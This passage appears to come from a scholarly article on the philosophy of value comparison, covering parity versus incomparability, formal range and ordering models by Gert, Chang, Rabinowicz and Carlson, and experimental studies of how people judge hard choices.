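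This evidence has a weak spot, which Dorr and colleagues concede in a note. The inference is less compelling if we say "*It is not the case that* Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's." They suggest that people may hear this as an objection to making the claim rather than a denial of it. Another possibility is that English speakers simply use "isn't as good as" to mean "worse than". They reply that the pattern also appears in other kinds of sentences, such as "None of Taylor's papers was as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's was better than any of them," where the negation seems to work normally.

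Their other argument starts from the inference "Kara is healthy and Sam is not healthy, so Kara is healthier than Sam." By the same reasoning, a career that is good is better than one that isn't. Defenders of the Small-Improvement Argument think that some legal career is neither better nor worse than either of two clarinet careers that differ by $10 in salary. Suppose that the better-paid clarinet career is good and the other isn't. If the legal career is good, it is better than the worse-paid clarinet career. If it isn't good, the better-paid clarinet career is better than it. Either way, the legal career can't be on a par with both.

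A defender of parity could say that the Small-Improvement Argument fails for that one pair of clarinet careers. But the reasons for thinking that $10 doesn't settle the comparison are the same all along the line. The same problem arises wherever one career is very good, or among the best, and the next isn't, so there would have to be many exceptions. If there are no exceptions, either all the careers in the line are good or none are, which is absurd. The remaining option is to reject the inference about Kara and Sam. Dorr and colleagues think the apparent failure of comparability is really a borderline case.

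*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2024) replies to the arguments that rest on the inference about Kara and Sam, and defends the possibility that some things are incomparable in value. Chang needs such a reply as much as Raz does, but a successful one would only show that parity is still possible, and would give no reason to prefer it to incomparability.

Chang could say that ordinary speech follows the Trichotomy Thesis because most people have never questioned it, and that language can reflect people's mistakes about value. Dorr and colleagues answer that the inferences people treat as valid help determine what their words mean. This reply has some force against Chang because her own argument relies on similar evidence. The Small-Improvement Argument needs PI-transitivity, and the best reason to accept that principle for value is that denying it sounds like a misuse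 of "equally good". If she trusts our sense of what follows there, she has to explain why we shouldn't trust it when we hear that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's and conclude that Kyle's is better.

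## Formal models of being on a par

Dorr and colleagues argue that English comparatives leave no room for parity. Even if they are right, someone could use "better" a little differently, and we could ask whether a fourth relation would then be consistent with the other three. Formal models help to answer this by specifying some items and exact rules for when one is better than another, equally good or on a par with it. If everything defenders of parity say about these relations is true in a model, their claims don't contradict each other, and we can work out what else follows from them. But a model can't show that any real careers or artists are on a par, just as a consistent description of curved space can't show that the space around us is curved.

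Chang's informal account leaves a lot open, so a formal model would be useful. Carlson also objects to her comparison of parity with the distance between London and Glasgow. One thing can be longer, heavier or better than another, but no city can be "distancier" than another, because distance is a property of the pair. Chang could instead say that things on a par differ in the quality of their value, not its amount. Carlson thinks this sounds more like incomparability. If we could compare amounts of value only between things of the same quality, things that differed in quality would be incomparable.

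Parity is symmetric, so if Mozart is on a par with Michelangelo, Michelangelo is on a par with Mozart. Nothing is on a par with itself, because everything is exactly as good as itself. It follows that parity isn't transitive. If it were, Mozart would be on a par with himself, since he is on a par with Michelangelo and Michelangelo is on a par with him. A formal model of parity should have these features and allow the pattern in the Small-Improvement Argument, where a slightly better version of one option still isn't better than the other.

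### A range of strengths for each option

In *Value and Parity* (2004), Joshua Gert proposed a model based on an account of "better" that goes back at least to Franz Brentano, who held in 1889 that one good is better than another if it is correct to prefer the first for its own sake. A. C. Ewing and T. M. Scanlon later gave similar accounts of value in general. These accounts concern what we *ought* to favour. Gert also considers what we *may* favour, which Rabinowicz regards as his main contribution.

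On Gert's account, one option is better than another if rationality requires us to prefer it, and two options are equally good if rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. In many cases rationality requires neither, and people who know the same facts and apply the same standards can rationally prefer different options. Gert thinks Chang's hard cases are like this. "Preferring" means being disposed to choose one option over the other, because the definition would be circular if it meant judging that option to be better.

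Gert gives each option a range of numbers, which stand for how strongly a rational person may favour it. Suppose the range for x is [10, 40] and the range for y is [5, 30]. You may favour both with strength 20 and be indifferent. You may also favour x with strength 30 and y with strength 10, and so prefer x, or do the reverse and prefer y. Neither is better, because you may prefer either one, and they aren't equally good, because you needn't be indifferent.

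Now suppose the range for y is [5, 9]. Even if you favour x as weakly as you may and y as strongly as you may, x wins by 10 to 9. You have to prefer x, so x is better. Gert calls the general principle the Range Rule:

x is better than y if and only if the lowest number in x's range is higher than the highest number in y's range.

The rule can represent some small improvements. In Gert's example, itching from poison ivy for a week is worse than itching for a day, but neither is better or worse than the pain of having a tooth filled. We could give the week of itching the range [10, 12], the day of itching [13, 15] and the filling [5, 20]. The day's range is entirely above the week's, and both overlap the filling's.

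Equality is harder to represent. Two different options are equally good only if their ranges consist of the same single number, because otherwise a rational person could prefer one of them. Gert accepts that equality will be rare on his model. This isn't a serious problem for Chang's purposes, since she thinks very different things are hardly ever exactly equal, but it is odd that two similar things would so rarely be equal.

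### Two proofs and four holidays

Chang's *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005) gives two short proofs that the Range Rule is wrong. One concerns options with identical ranges, such as [10, 40] and [10, 40]. Under the Range Rule, neither is better than the other, and Gert doesn't count them as equal. But any item has the same range as itself and is as good as itself, so Chang concludes that identical ranges must always represent equality.

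Rabinowicz replies that this proof rests on a misunderstanding. A rational person may favour x with any strength from 10 to 40, but she can't favour it with two strengths at once, so she must be indifferent between x and itself. This is a good answer to the proof as stated, but it doesn't carry over to Chang's version about an item and its exact twin. If two identical prints have the range [10, 40], Gert's model allows a person to favour one with strength 40 and the other with strength 10, so the model would make it rational to prefer one print to an exact copy of it.

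Chang's other proof assumes that if two options are on a par, we can improve either of them a little without making it better than the other. Suppose x has the range [10, 40] and y has the range [5, 30]. By the Range Rule, an improved version of x is better than the original only if its range starts above 40, which is also above the top of y's range, so the improved version is better than y. Whenever two ranges overlap, any improvement to the option with the higher top makes it better than the other. In the poison ivy example, we could improve the itch without making it better than the filling, but we couldn't improve the filling without making it better than the itch.

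Rabinowicz makes essentially the same objection with a single example. His four options are a trip to Australia, a trip to South Africa, and each of these trips with a $100 bonus. Each trip is better with the bonus than without it. But Australia with the bonus doesn't seem better than South Africa without it, and South Africa with the bonus doesn't seem better than Australia without it.

No set of ranges fits this. By the Range Rule, the range for Australia with the bonus must be entirely above the range for plain Australia, and likewise for South Africa. If plain Australia's range reaches at least as high as plain South Africa's, the range for Australia with the bonus is entirely above both. That makes Australia with the bonus better than plain South Africa, which we ruled out. If plain South Africa's range reaches at least as high as plain Australia's, the same reasoning makes South Africa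 with the bonus better than plain Australia.

Rabinowicz says he learned this from the Swedish philosopher Sven Danielsson in the 1970s. It is a more persuasive objection than Chang's second proof because it needs only one example like the four trips, and doesn't assume that for any two options on a par, we can improve either one.

The Range Rule fails here because it demands too much of a small improvement. A $100 bonus makes a trip slightly better, but the rule absurdly requires the weakest rational enthusiasm for the trip with the bonus to be stronger than the strongest rational enthusiasm for the trip without it. If the range for the plain trip is [10, 30], the range for the trip with the bonus should be something like [11, 31].

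### Letting the ranges of better and worse options overlap

Chang considers a less strict rule, which she calls the Pareto Interval Rule. One option is better than another if the top and bottom of its range are both at least as high as the other's and the ranges aren't identical. Options with identical ranges are equally good. Two options are on a par if one's range has both a higher top and a lower bottom than the other's. An option with the range [10, 40] is now better than one with [5, 30], but options with [10, 30] and [5, 40] are on a par.

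This rule can handle the four trips if Australia has the range [10, 30] without the bonus and [11, 31] with it, and South Africa has [5, 40] without and [6, 41] with. Each bonus then makes its trip better. Both Australian ranges lie inside both South African ones, so every Australian trip is on a par with every South African trip.

Gert pointed out that ranges can overlap in six ways. They can touch at one point, overlap partly, share a top, share a bottom, lie one inside the other, or be identical. He thought these were too diverse to represent a single relation such as parity. Chang proves that under certain assumptions only one of the six can represent it. Some of the assumptions are about the relations: "better" is transitive, parity is symmetric, no two of the four relations hold between the same pair, and we can improve either of two options on a par without making it better than the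 other. Others are about the ranges: a range entirely above another represents "better", only identical ranges represent "equally good", and turning a diagram upside down turns "better" into "worse". After an initial step, forty-six rules remain possible. The assumptions other than the one about improvement reduce these to four, and adding the improvement assumption leaves only the Pareto Interval Rule.

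Chang proves that this is the only rule that could work, then argues that it fails. Suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in tastiness. A mixture of apple and orange might be better than either alone but not better than pineapple, which tastes quite different. Each of the other two mixtures could likewise be better than its own ingredients but not better than the remaining juice.

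Under the Pareto Interval Rule, three options can all be on a par with one another only if their ranges are nested. Suppose the ranges are [0, 100] for apple juice, [10, 90] for orange and [20, 80] for pineapple. If the mixture of apple and pineapple is better than both, the top of its range is at least 100 and the bottom is at least 20, so it is also better than orange. The rule allows the other two mixtures to be as Chang describes, but any drink that is better than the juices with the widest and narrowest ranges must also be better than the juice with the middle range. Chang calls this "pair dictatorship".

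The juices are a good counterexample because there is no reason for one of them to be in the middle. Under the Pareto Interval Rule, a range is in effect a pair of scores, its top and its bottom, and one option is better than another if it scores at least as high on both and their ranges differ. Two scores are too few to represent the juices, but three are enough. Let apple score (2, 1, 1), orange (1, 2, 1) and pineapple (1, 1, 2), and let each mixture take the higher of its ingredients' scores in each position. Apple and orange together score (2, 2, 1), which beats apple and orange separately but doesn't beat pineapple. The other mixtures work the same way.

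Rabinowicz uses a different example, a pattern of six items from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, and cites a theorem that explains both examples. Rules of this kind can represent any pattern of betterness that comes from taking two complete rankings and calling one item better than another when it is higher in both. They can't represent patterns that need three rankings.

Rabinowicz also objects that overlapping ranges break Gert's connection between "better" and required preference. If the plain trip to Australia has the range [10, 30] and the trip with the bonus has [11, 31], a person could favour the plain trip with strength 25 and the better one with strength 15. She would then prefer the worse trip, and nothing in the model would make this irrational. Chang can avoid the objection because she doesn't think the numbers have to stand for strengths of preference. Anyone who thinks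 they do needs a way to rule out certain *combinations* of strengths, and a separate range for each option can't do that.

### Rankings a rational person could have

Rabinowicz therefore drops ranges and considers whole rankings. Imagine every way in which a rational person who is familiar with the options could rank them all with respect to the covering value. Rabinowicz calls these the permissible preference orderings. Each has to be internally consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But an ordering may have gaps, which are pairs between which the person has no preference and isn't indifferent either. Rabinowicz defines the value relations as follows:

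- x is better than y if every permissible ordering ranks x above y.
- x and y are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them level.
- x and y are on a par if at least one permissible ordering ranks x above y and at least one ranks y above x.
- x and y are incomparable if every permissible ordering has a gap between them.

We can test this on the four trips. Suppose there are just two permissible orderings, one for people who prefer Australia and one for people who prefer South Africa:

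1. Australia with the bonus, Australia, South Africa with the bonus, South Africa.
2. South Africa with the bonus, South Africa, Australia with the bonus, Australia.

Both orderings rank each trip higher with its bonus than without, so the bonus always makes a trip better. The orderings disagree about every comparison between Australia and South Africa, so these pairs are on a par. Adding orderings in which $100 does change which country ranks higher would not alter these results. Nobody can rationally prefer a trip without the bonus to the same trip with it, because no permissible ordering ranks them that way.

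Several principles about value follow from the definitions. If every ordering ranks A above B and B above C, every ordering ranks A above C, so "better" is transitive. If A and B are equally good and A+ is better than A, every ordering ranks A+ above A and ranks A and B equally, so A+ is better than B. This is PI-transitivity, on which the Small-Improvement Argument depends. Rabinowicz admits that deriving the principles this way is somewhat backwards. Many people think "better" is transitive by definition, but the model derives this from the transitivity of a rational person's preferences, which is less certain.

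The permissible orderings in Rabinowicz's model have almost the same formal structure as the sharpenings of the vagueness view, but their interpretation is different. If only some of the orderings rank Mozart higher, the claim that he was more creative is false in Rabinowicz's model but neither true nor false on the vagueness view. The formal structure doesn't determine which interpretation is right, so the model gives Broome no reason to give up his view.

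The economist Amartya Sen had used the idea of taking what several rankings have in common since the 1970s, and Chang's 2002 book *Making Comparisons Count* contains a version in which each ranking is a legitimate *evaluation* of the options. Rabinowicz finds that version puzzling. If Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par, neither is better, so an evaluation that ranks Mozart higher is incorrect, and it is hard to see how it could be legitimate. A preference for Mozart doesn't have this problem, because a person can prefer Mozart without believing he was better.

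### Four attitudes and fifteen kinds of pair

The definition of incomparability depends on the difference between indifference and a preference gap. A person who is indifferent between two jobs is equally ready to take either and chooses without difficulty. A person with a gap sees reasons on both sides that she can't or won't balance. She may have to take one, but her choice doesn't come from a settled disposition to choose it for those reasons.

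One can have four attitudes to a pair of options: preferring x, preferring y, being indifferent, and having no preference. For a given pair, one or more of these may be rational, in any combination. Since each attitude is either rational or not, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or 15 without the one in which no attitude is rational. The table sorts these 15 by the relation they represent.

| Attitudes that are rational | Relation between x and y | Kinds |
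|---|---|---|
| Only preferring x | x is better | 1 |
| Only preferring y | x is worse | 1 |
| Only indifference | Equally good | 1 |
| Preferring x, or indifference | x is at least as good as y, but neither better nor equal | 1 |
| Preferring y, or indifference | x is at most as good as y, but neither worse nor equal | 1 |
| Preferring x and preferring y, with or without either of the other two attitudes | On a par | 4 |
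| Only having no preference | Incomparable | 1 |
| Having no preference, and some but not all of the others, with at most one direction of preference | No standard name | 5 |

Parity therefore covers four of the fifteen kinds. In two of them, which Rabinowicz calls "fully on a par", a rational person must either prefer one option or be indifferent. In the other two, she may also do neither.

He leaves open whether all fifteen kinds occur. Even when it is rational to prefer either of two options, it may not be rational to be indifferent between them. David Braddon-Mitchell offered him the example of a person who knows both analytic and continental philosophy. This person may rationally prefer either, but indifference between them seems irrational. If indifference and having no preference are always rational for options on a par, only one kind of parity is left, in which all four attitudes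 are rational.

Some relations in the table seem to conflict with Chang's view that better, worse, equally good and on a par are the only basic ways for things to be comparable. In one, it is rational to prefer x to y and rational to be indifferent, but irrational to prefer y. The two are fully comparable, but none of Chang's four relations seems to fit. Rabinowicz says that x is at least as good as y, and so gives up the usual definition of "at least as good as" as "better or equally good". In her book, Chang would have called such options on a par. Rabinowicz thinks that is implausible because parity should be symmetric and this relation is not. If such pairs exist, showing that two options are comparable, but that neither is better and they are not equally good, would not show that they are on a par.

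Relations between pairs don't capture all the information either. Rabinowicz suggests that Monet, Cézanne and Mondrian might all be on a par as artists, even though anyone who prefers Monet to Mondrian should also prefer Cézanne to Mondrian, because Monet and Cézanne are so similar. That requirement involves all three artists at once. A partial ordering can rank three items in 29 ways (Rabinowicz counts 28), so the same method of counting gives 2²⁹ − 1 relations among three things, more than 536 million. The taxonomy lists what the definitions allow and shouldn't be read as a discovery of that many relations in the world. The same procedure produces parity, "better" and "equally good".

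It is less clear whether the model separates parity from incomparability in the way Chang and Raz need. In the model, two options are incomparable only if it would be irrational to prefer either one or to be indifferent between them. A person and a state of affairs might meet this standard, but Rabinowicz isn't sure that two things to which the covering value applies ever do. His best candidates are tragic choices like the one in *Sophie's Choice*, where a mother has to decide which of her children to save. Even there, he wonders whether preferring one child would be irrational or only morally wrong.

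Raz doesn't seem to mean anything this strong when he says that careers in law and music are incomparable. He thinks a person may choose either, and he needn't think it irrational to prefer one. If it isn't irrational, the careers are on a par by Rabinowicz's definition, although Raz says they can't be compared. Rabinowicz calls options "weakly incomparable" when it is rational, but not required, to have no preference between them. He doesn't call them simply incomparable because we don't call something undesirable just because people are free not to desire it. This is reasonable as a point about words, but most of what Raz calls incomparable would then count as on a par, as Chang holds, without either of them having changed their mind about any career.

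### Parity from "better" alone

Carlson defines parity without mentioning preferences. Suppose that legal careers are identical except for salaries in whole dollars. Those paying from $70,000 to $90,000 are neither better nor worse than a certain philosophical career, nor equal to it, while those paying more are better and those paying less are worse. The legal career at $90,000 isn't better than the philosophical one, but every legal career that is better than it is also better than the philosophical one. Carlson would call it "almost better". In general, x is almost better than y if x isn't better than y but at least one of these conditions holds:

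- everything better than x is also better than y, or
- everything worse than y is also worse than x.

Two things are then on a par if neither is better than the other and some third thing is either better than one and almost better than the other, or worse than one and almost worse than the other. The legal career at $80,000 is on a par with the philosophical career because the legal career at $90,000 is better than the first and almost better than the second. Equally good careers don't fit the definition, since anything better than one is better than the other.

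The definition surprisingly implies that the legal career at $90,000 is on a par with the philosophical one, even though any raise would make it the better career. So if options come in steps like these, Chang can't say that we can always improve either of two options on a par without making it better than the other. Carlson doesn't think this should worry defenders of parity. This consequence doesn't help defend Gert's Range Rule, which never allows us to improve each of the two options in this way, even in the middle of the zone.

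Raz could accept every fact about these careers and still say that the ones in the middle are incomparable with the philosophical career. To show that they are comparable, Carlson uses a version of Chang's Chaining Argument. The legal career at $90,001 is better than the philosophical one and so comparable with it. The career at $90,000 pays only a dollar less, so it should be comparable too, and so should the one below it. He also supports the first step by arguing that the career at $90,000 is so close to the border that any slight improvement, in any respect, would make it better than the philosophical one. He concedes that without the Chaining Argument there is no obvious way to show that the pairs he picks out are comparable. The objections from Andersson and Elson therefore apply to the definition as well. The definition identifies exactly which pairs Chang has in mind, but it doesn't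 settle whether she describes them correctly.

Rabinowicz gives two counterexamples to Carlson's definition. In the first, there are only three things, x, y and z, and z is better than x, but nothing else is better than anything. By Carlson's definition x and y are on a par, because z is better than x and almost better than y. It is almost better than y because nothing is better than z. But preferring x, preferring y and being indifferent between them might all be irrational, in which case Rabinowicz would call x and y incomparable. In the second example, there are only two things, neither better than the other. Carlson's definition requires a third thing, so the two can't be on a par, although it might be rational to prefer either.

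These examples show that the two definitions aren't logically equivalent, but they are only a minor problem for Carlson's. He means his definition to cover all *possible* bearers of a kind of value, and a world with two or three things leaves out nearly all of them. For any career, for example, there is a possible one that pays a little more.

Rabinowicz also has a more general argument that we can't define parity in terms of better, worse and equal. Suppose we know, for every pair of options, whether rationality requires us to prefer one or be indifferent. Where it requires neither, we still don't know which preferences it permits, so we can't tell whether the options are on a par or incomparable. The argument is sound if value relations consist in required and permitted preferences, which neither Carlson nor Chang assumes.

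### Whether a definition would explain parity away

Gert presented his model as a defence of the Trichotomy Thesis. He thought that better, worse and equally good could account for Chang's cases without a fourth relation, once we understood those three in terms of mistakes in choice. Chang replies that Gert's definitions treat all the relations alike. He defines the better option as the one it would be a mistake not to choose, and he can describe parity in the same terms, as a case where choosing either option is no mistake and may still be no mistake after one of them improves slightly. If this explains parity away, it explains "better" away too. Likewise, even if we can define every colour by wavelengths of light, red is still as much a colour as blue.

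Rabinowicz agrees with Chang about this. He thinks Gert misdescribed his own result, which is that the three familiar kinds of *preference* are enough to account for parity. It doesn't follow that comparable things can be related in value in only three ways.

If we could first show that nothing is incomparable, we could try to explain parity away by defining it as "not better, not worse and not equally good". Chang answers that we could then define "better" in the same way, as "not worse, not equally good and not on a par". We could also define red as "not blue, not green" and so on through the other colours. That definition might pick out exactly the red things, but being red isn't just a matter of not being the other colours.

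The comparison with colour is a good reply to Gert, but it also makes it easier to see that Chang hasn't given parity any positive content. We know that the list leaves out what red is because we have seen red things. Someone who has no sense of what it is for two artists to be on a par can't check a definition of parity in that way. Rabinowicz's account would fill this gap, because on his account two artists are on a par when it is rational to prefer either one.

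Chang turns down this help because she thinks that how two things compare in value is a different question from how a rational person should respond to them. The answers may be connected, but we have to argue for the connection, not build it into the meaning of "better". For example, Gert's definition makes it a contradiction to say that a person may sometimes rationally choose an option that is good enough over a better one. Chang doesn't accept this claim, but she doubts that a definition alone can refute those who do. Rabinowicz replies to Slote's hotel case that it involves two covering values. This might deal with some examples, but it wouldn't show that the claim is self-contradictory.

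Defining value by preference also faces a well-known problem, which Rabinowicz acknowledges. Sometimes we should prefer a thing for reasons unrelated to how good it is. If a millionaire offered to save a hundred lives if you came to prefer instant coffee to fresh, you would have an excellent reason to try, but instant coffee wouldn't taste any better. Defenders of the definition have to exclude reasons of this kind, and Rabinowicz leaves that task aside.

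Chang's most relevant objection is that Gert's account of parity is too broad because it could also fit incomparable options. She says reason doesn't apply to the choice between such options, so choosing either is no mistake, and this may remain true after one of them improves. Rabinowicz can answer that being free to choose either option doesn't make a person free to prefer either, since someone facing incomparable options has to pick one without preferring it.

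That answer makes the difference between parity and incomparability depend on the difference between preferring and merely picking, which isn't always easy to see. Someone who deliberates for months between law and philosophy and then enrols in law school may find it hard to say whether she came to prefer law or just had to stop deliberating. On Chang's view, the two careers could be on a par whatever the student's state of mind, and their parity could help to explain why it was rational for the student to choose either. For Rabinowicz, parity can't explain why it is rational to prefer either career, because that is what being on a par means.

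## Experiments on how people judge hard comparisons

Chang objected that Regan has to treat a common and systematic judgment as a mistake, but no one knew how common it was until two philosophers surveyed the public. In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) asked 99 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to compare a successful legal career with a successful career in art. Participants could answer that the legal career was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. They then answered the same question with two holidays added to the legal career. Lastly, they compared the legal career with the holidays to the legal career without them.

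Anyone who answers "neither" twice and then says that the holidays make the legal career better has accepted all three premises of the Small-Improvement Argument. Another 97 people answered the same questions about two law firms, a choice that two extra holidays should settle. In a second study, the hard choice was between going out with friends once a week and doing sports once a week, the easy choice was between two fitness clubs, and the improvement was one dollar.

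| Comparison | Participants | "Neither" before and after the improvement | Accepted all three premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer or artist | 99 | 33 | 20 |
| Two law firms | 97 | 9 | 1 |
| Friends or sports | 105 | 24 | 17 |
| Two fitness clubs | 104 | 20 | 4 |

Messerli and Reuter conclude that a majority of people accept the third premise in hard cases, because 20 of 33 (61%) and 17 of 24 (71%) did so. The first result isn't clearly different from an even split, and both percentages are of people who had already accepted the first two premises. Only a fifth of everyone who compared law with art accepted all three premises, and about a sixth did for friends and sports. Most of the others had ranked the options straight away. Chang's pattern was a minority response even to a standard philosophers' example, but this isn't evidence against her, because a comparison can be hard for one person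 and easy for another.

Messerli and Reuter also say that people who accept all three premises violate transitivity. They mean the principle that if A+ is better than A, and B isn't better than A, then A+ is better than B. This principle follows from the usual assumptions if one item is always better than, worse than or equal to another. Chang and Raz both deny that condition, so on their views these participants haven't reasoned badly.

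### Could the participants just have been unsure?

Messerli and Reuter think their data refute Regan, but participants could not answer "equally good" or "I can't tell". A person who couldn't tell whether law or art was better would probably have picked "neither better nor worse", because the other two answers would have fit even less well. The question also didn't specify in what respect one career might be better, although participants were meant to go by their own preferences.

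The two philosophers reply that nobody can predict how a career in art will turn out, but most people know what an evening with friends and a session of sports are like, and the results were similar. That is a good answer to the suggestion that people lacked facts about the options. They add that if the options were merely too close for people to tell which was better, it would be implausible for most people still to be unable to tell once one of them improved. But Regan's view predicts exactly that. Someone who can compare friends and sports only roughly won't notice a one-dollar improvement, just as a kitchen scale doesn't register a chip glued to a stone. Regan would also expect the contrast between hard and easy pairs, because two fitness clubs are so alike that a dollar makes a noticeable difference.

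### Measuring incomparability in holidays

In their most ambitious study, Messerli and Reuter try to show that people don't regard the options in a hard case as incomparable. They asked 155 people to compare careers in law and architecture. The 71 who said that neither was better were then asked how many additional holidays, from 0 to 21, would make them choose one of the careers. The average answer was about nine. The participants also rated how important holidays were to them.

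Messerli and Reuter reason that if the two careers are incomparable, extra holidays can't make one better than the other. A person who eventually chooses law must then be choosing it for the holidays, so people who care a lot about holidays should need fewer of them. If the careers are roughly comparable, they think the number needed depends mainly on how rough the comparison is, and the importance of holidays should make little difference. They found almost no correlation between how many extra holidays people needed and how much they cared about holidays (r = −0.07), and concluded that parity or rough equality fits the data better than incomparability.

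But on any of the views, people who care more about holidays should need fewer of them. Suppose two people think that law would need an advantage worth 12 units to beat architecture. If a holiday is worth one unit to the first person and three units to the second, they will need 12 holidays and 4 holidays respectively. This is true whether the careers start out incomparable, on a par, or too close for either person to call. So the missing correlation doesn't favour parity. It more likely means that the answers were noisy, or that a rating of how important holidays are doesn't measure what one more holiday is worth. People may also differ in how big an advantage they need, which would hide the correlation on any of the views. The sample of 71 is also small, and the result is compatible with a true correlation of about −0.3.

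Messerli and Reuter take incomparability to mean that no incentive could make the options comparable, although their scale didn't let participants answer that no number of holidays would be enough. On Raz's account, by contrast, a legal career and an architectural career can be incomparable even if a legal career with three more weeks of holiday is better than the architectural one.

The results also don't rule out the other readings of hard cases. Messerli and Reuter treat Chang's parity and Griffin's and Parfit's rough equality as one view, so their results can't favour one over the other. If Broome is right and the two careers are a borderline case of "better", people might well say that neither is better, stick to that when one career gains two extra holidays, and change their minds when it gains ten.

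### Whether people would toss a coin

The closest thing to a replication is *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (2017), by the same two philosophers. Reuter and Messerli asked participants to name two drinks, events or courses of study for which they "could not tell" which was better or worse, then told them that one option came with a 5% discount. Reuter and Messerli classed participants who still said that neither was better as facing a hard case, and those who now preferred the discounted option as facing a simple one.

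Peter Schaber claimed that people are willing to toss a coin between two exactly equal options but find this inappropriate when the options are only roughly equal. Reuter and Messerli asked 146 people whether flipping a coin would be an appropriate way to decide. In hard cases 37 of 64 (58%) said yes, compared with 53 of 82 (65%) in simple cases, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for drinks, events or courses. In another study, acceptance depended on how much was at stake. When the choice was between two countries to live in for a year, 75% accepted a coin toss, but only 50% did for a stay of 25 years. One participant objected that a major decision can't be left to random chance.

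This is good evidence against Schaber, whose claim was about what people find appropriate, but weaker evidence against Chang. Her coin-flip test is about whether a toss can settle which option is better, whereas the survey was about whether a toss is an acceptable way to choose. A person can toss a coin to decide between Sweden and Ireland and still think that the coin hasn't shown which is the better place to live. But the survey should make us cautious about identifying hard cases by a feeling that a coin toss is inappropriate, since that feeling may come from the importance of the decision.

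Reuter and Messerli also repeated the third question from their earlier studies. Only 6 of the 21 people with a hard choice between drinks said that the discounted drink was better than the same drink at full price. For events, 3 of 14 people said the discounted option was better, and for courses, 17 of 29 did. Reuter and Messerli suggest that people accept the third premise only when a choice is important. Their earlier result for friends and sports doesn't fit this very well, since 71% accepted the premise even though only a dollar was at stake.

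The order of the questions explains more. When Reuter and Messerli asked a new group only whether the discounted option was better than the same one without the discount, between 85% and 91% said yes. People who had just dismissed the discount as too small to matter seem to have gone on dismissing it. Drawing on an idea of Nien-hê Hsieh's, Reuter and Messerli suggest that people sort options into broad grades, like a teacher who gives only As and Bs, and that a 5% discount isn't enough to move a drink into a higher grade. On this explanation the first two answers needn't reveal parity, because one option can be slightly better than another in the same grade.

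The wording of the task also makes these results harder to use against Regan. Reuter and Messerli asked for options that participants "could not tell" apart in value, which is how Regan would describe a hard case.

### Letting people decline to rank

Economists study preference gaps like those in Rabinowicz's model as incomplete preferences. Most experiments can't detect these gaps because they require participants to choose an option.

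Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people online to compare pairs of gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Besides the usual option of ranking one gamble higher, participants could rank the two exactly the same or say that they didn't know how they ranked them. To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti used each person's answers to estimate their preferences, and paid some participants according to what the estimate predicted they would choose in a further question. The estimate excluded answers of "I don't know".

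In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment on gambles, about 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know how two options compared, but they said so in only about 3% of comparisons. They didn't seem to confuse this answer with indifference. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Participants also tended to say "I don't know" when the gambles were very different and "the same" when they were more alike. Chang's hard cases also involve very different options, so the experiment is more relevant to parity than its subject suggests.

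As a check, Nielsen and Rigotti gave 200 more people some gambles with payoffs hidden behind symbols. When two gambles each paid either $14 or a hidden amount that differed between them, 36% said they didn't know how they ranked them. When the payoffs were long sums containing hidden amounts, about half did. These people couldn't rank the gambles because they lacked information. So when other people say "I don't know", we can't tell from that answer alone whether they face incomparable options, options on a par, or a sum they can't do.

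Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, had people choose among headsets in groups of up to five. Some participants could postpone a choice by answering "I'm not choosing now". If that group was selected at the end and they had won a headset, they paid £1 for postponing in one experiment and 50p in another. About 35% of them postponed at least once. Participants could try the headsets on before their final choice in the first experiment but not in the second, yet they postponed about equally often. So they probably weren't just paying for more information, though they may have wanted time to think. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that postponing alone doesn't prove that someone's preferences are incomplete.

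They also describe an experiment by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer that comes very close to the Small-Improvement Argument. People could commit to a lottery or a sum of money and earn a small bonus, or keep both options open for a week without the bonus. Someone who is indifferent between the two should take the bonus, so turning it down suggests that she wasn't indifferent. *Towards a positive economic theory of indecisiveness*, the abstract of a dissertation on this work, reports significant violations of the assumption that people can rank every pair. This is better evidence than Messerli and Reuter's that people don't regard the options as equal, because people who kept both options open gave up the bonus. But a person who expects to know her own mind better next week also has a reason to wait.

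A third method is to let people randomize. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found that about half of their participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, point out that people may also randomize because they are indifferent or like to hedge. To separate these motives, they asked participants to bet on which of two shapes was larger. Participants could split their bet between the two, and stated a range of odds at which they would swap each bet for a lottery. Many gave combinations of answers that Halevy and colleagues had worked out were impossible for someone with complete preferences. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, attributes only a small share of randomizing to incomplete preferences and most of it to choices that vary at random.

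The shapes are a useful test of Regan's view. One of the two was larger, and careful measurement would have shown which. The participants who couldn't rank the bets had incomplete preferences because they didn't know this fact. Economists can therefore show that a person's preferences have gaps without showing that there are gaps in the values of the options.

### Comparing whole lives

*Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) studies comparisons much closer to career choices than those between gambles or shapes. Burone and Decancq asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with alternatives that differed in income, health and social relations, and allowed them to answer "Don't know". They wanted to find the income that, with perfect health and social relations, would give a person a life as good for her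 as her actual one. For many people there was a range of such incomes instead of a single one, much like the range of salaries at which a legal career is neither better nor worse than a philosophical one.

About 26% of respondents said at some point that they couldn't rank their life against an alternative. They usually did so early on and took longer over their answers, which makes it unlikely that they were just being lazy. Burone and Decancq don't claim to know the cause, but they mention that people may find unfamiliar comparisons difficult, may not have finished forming their preferences, or may be comparing things that can't be measured against each other. When each person is scored by the top of her range of possible scores instead of the bottom, only 42% of the people in the poorest-scoring tenth stay there.

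### Common judgments and true ones

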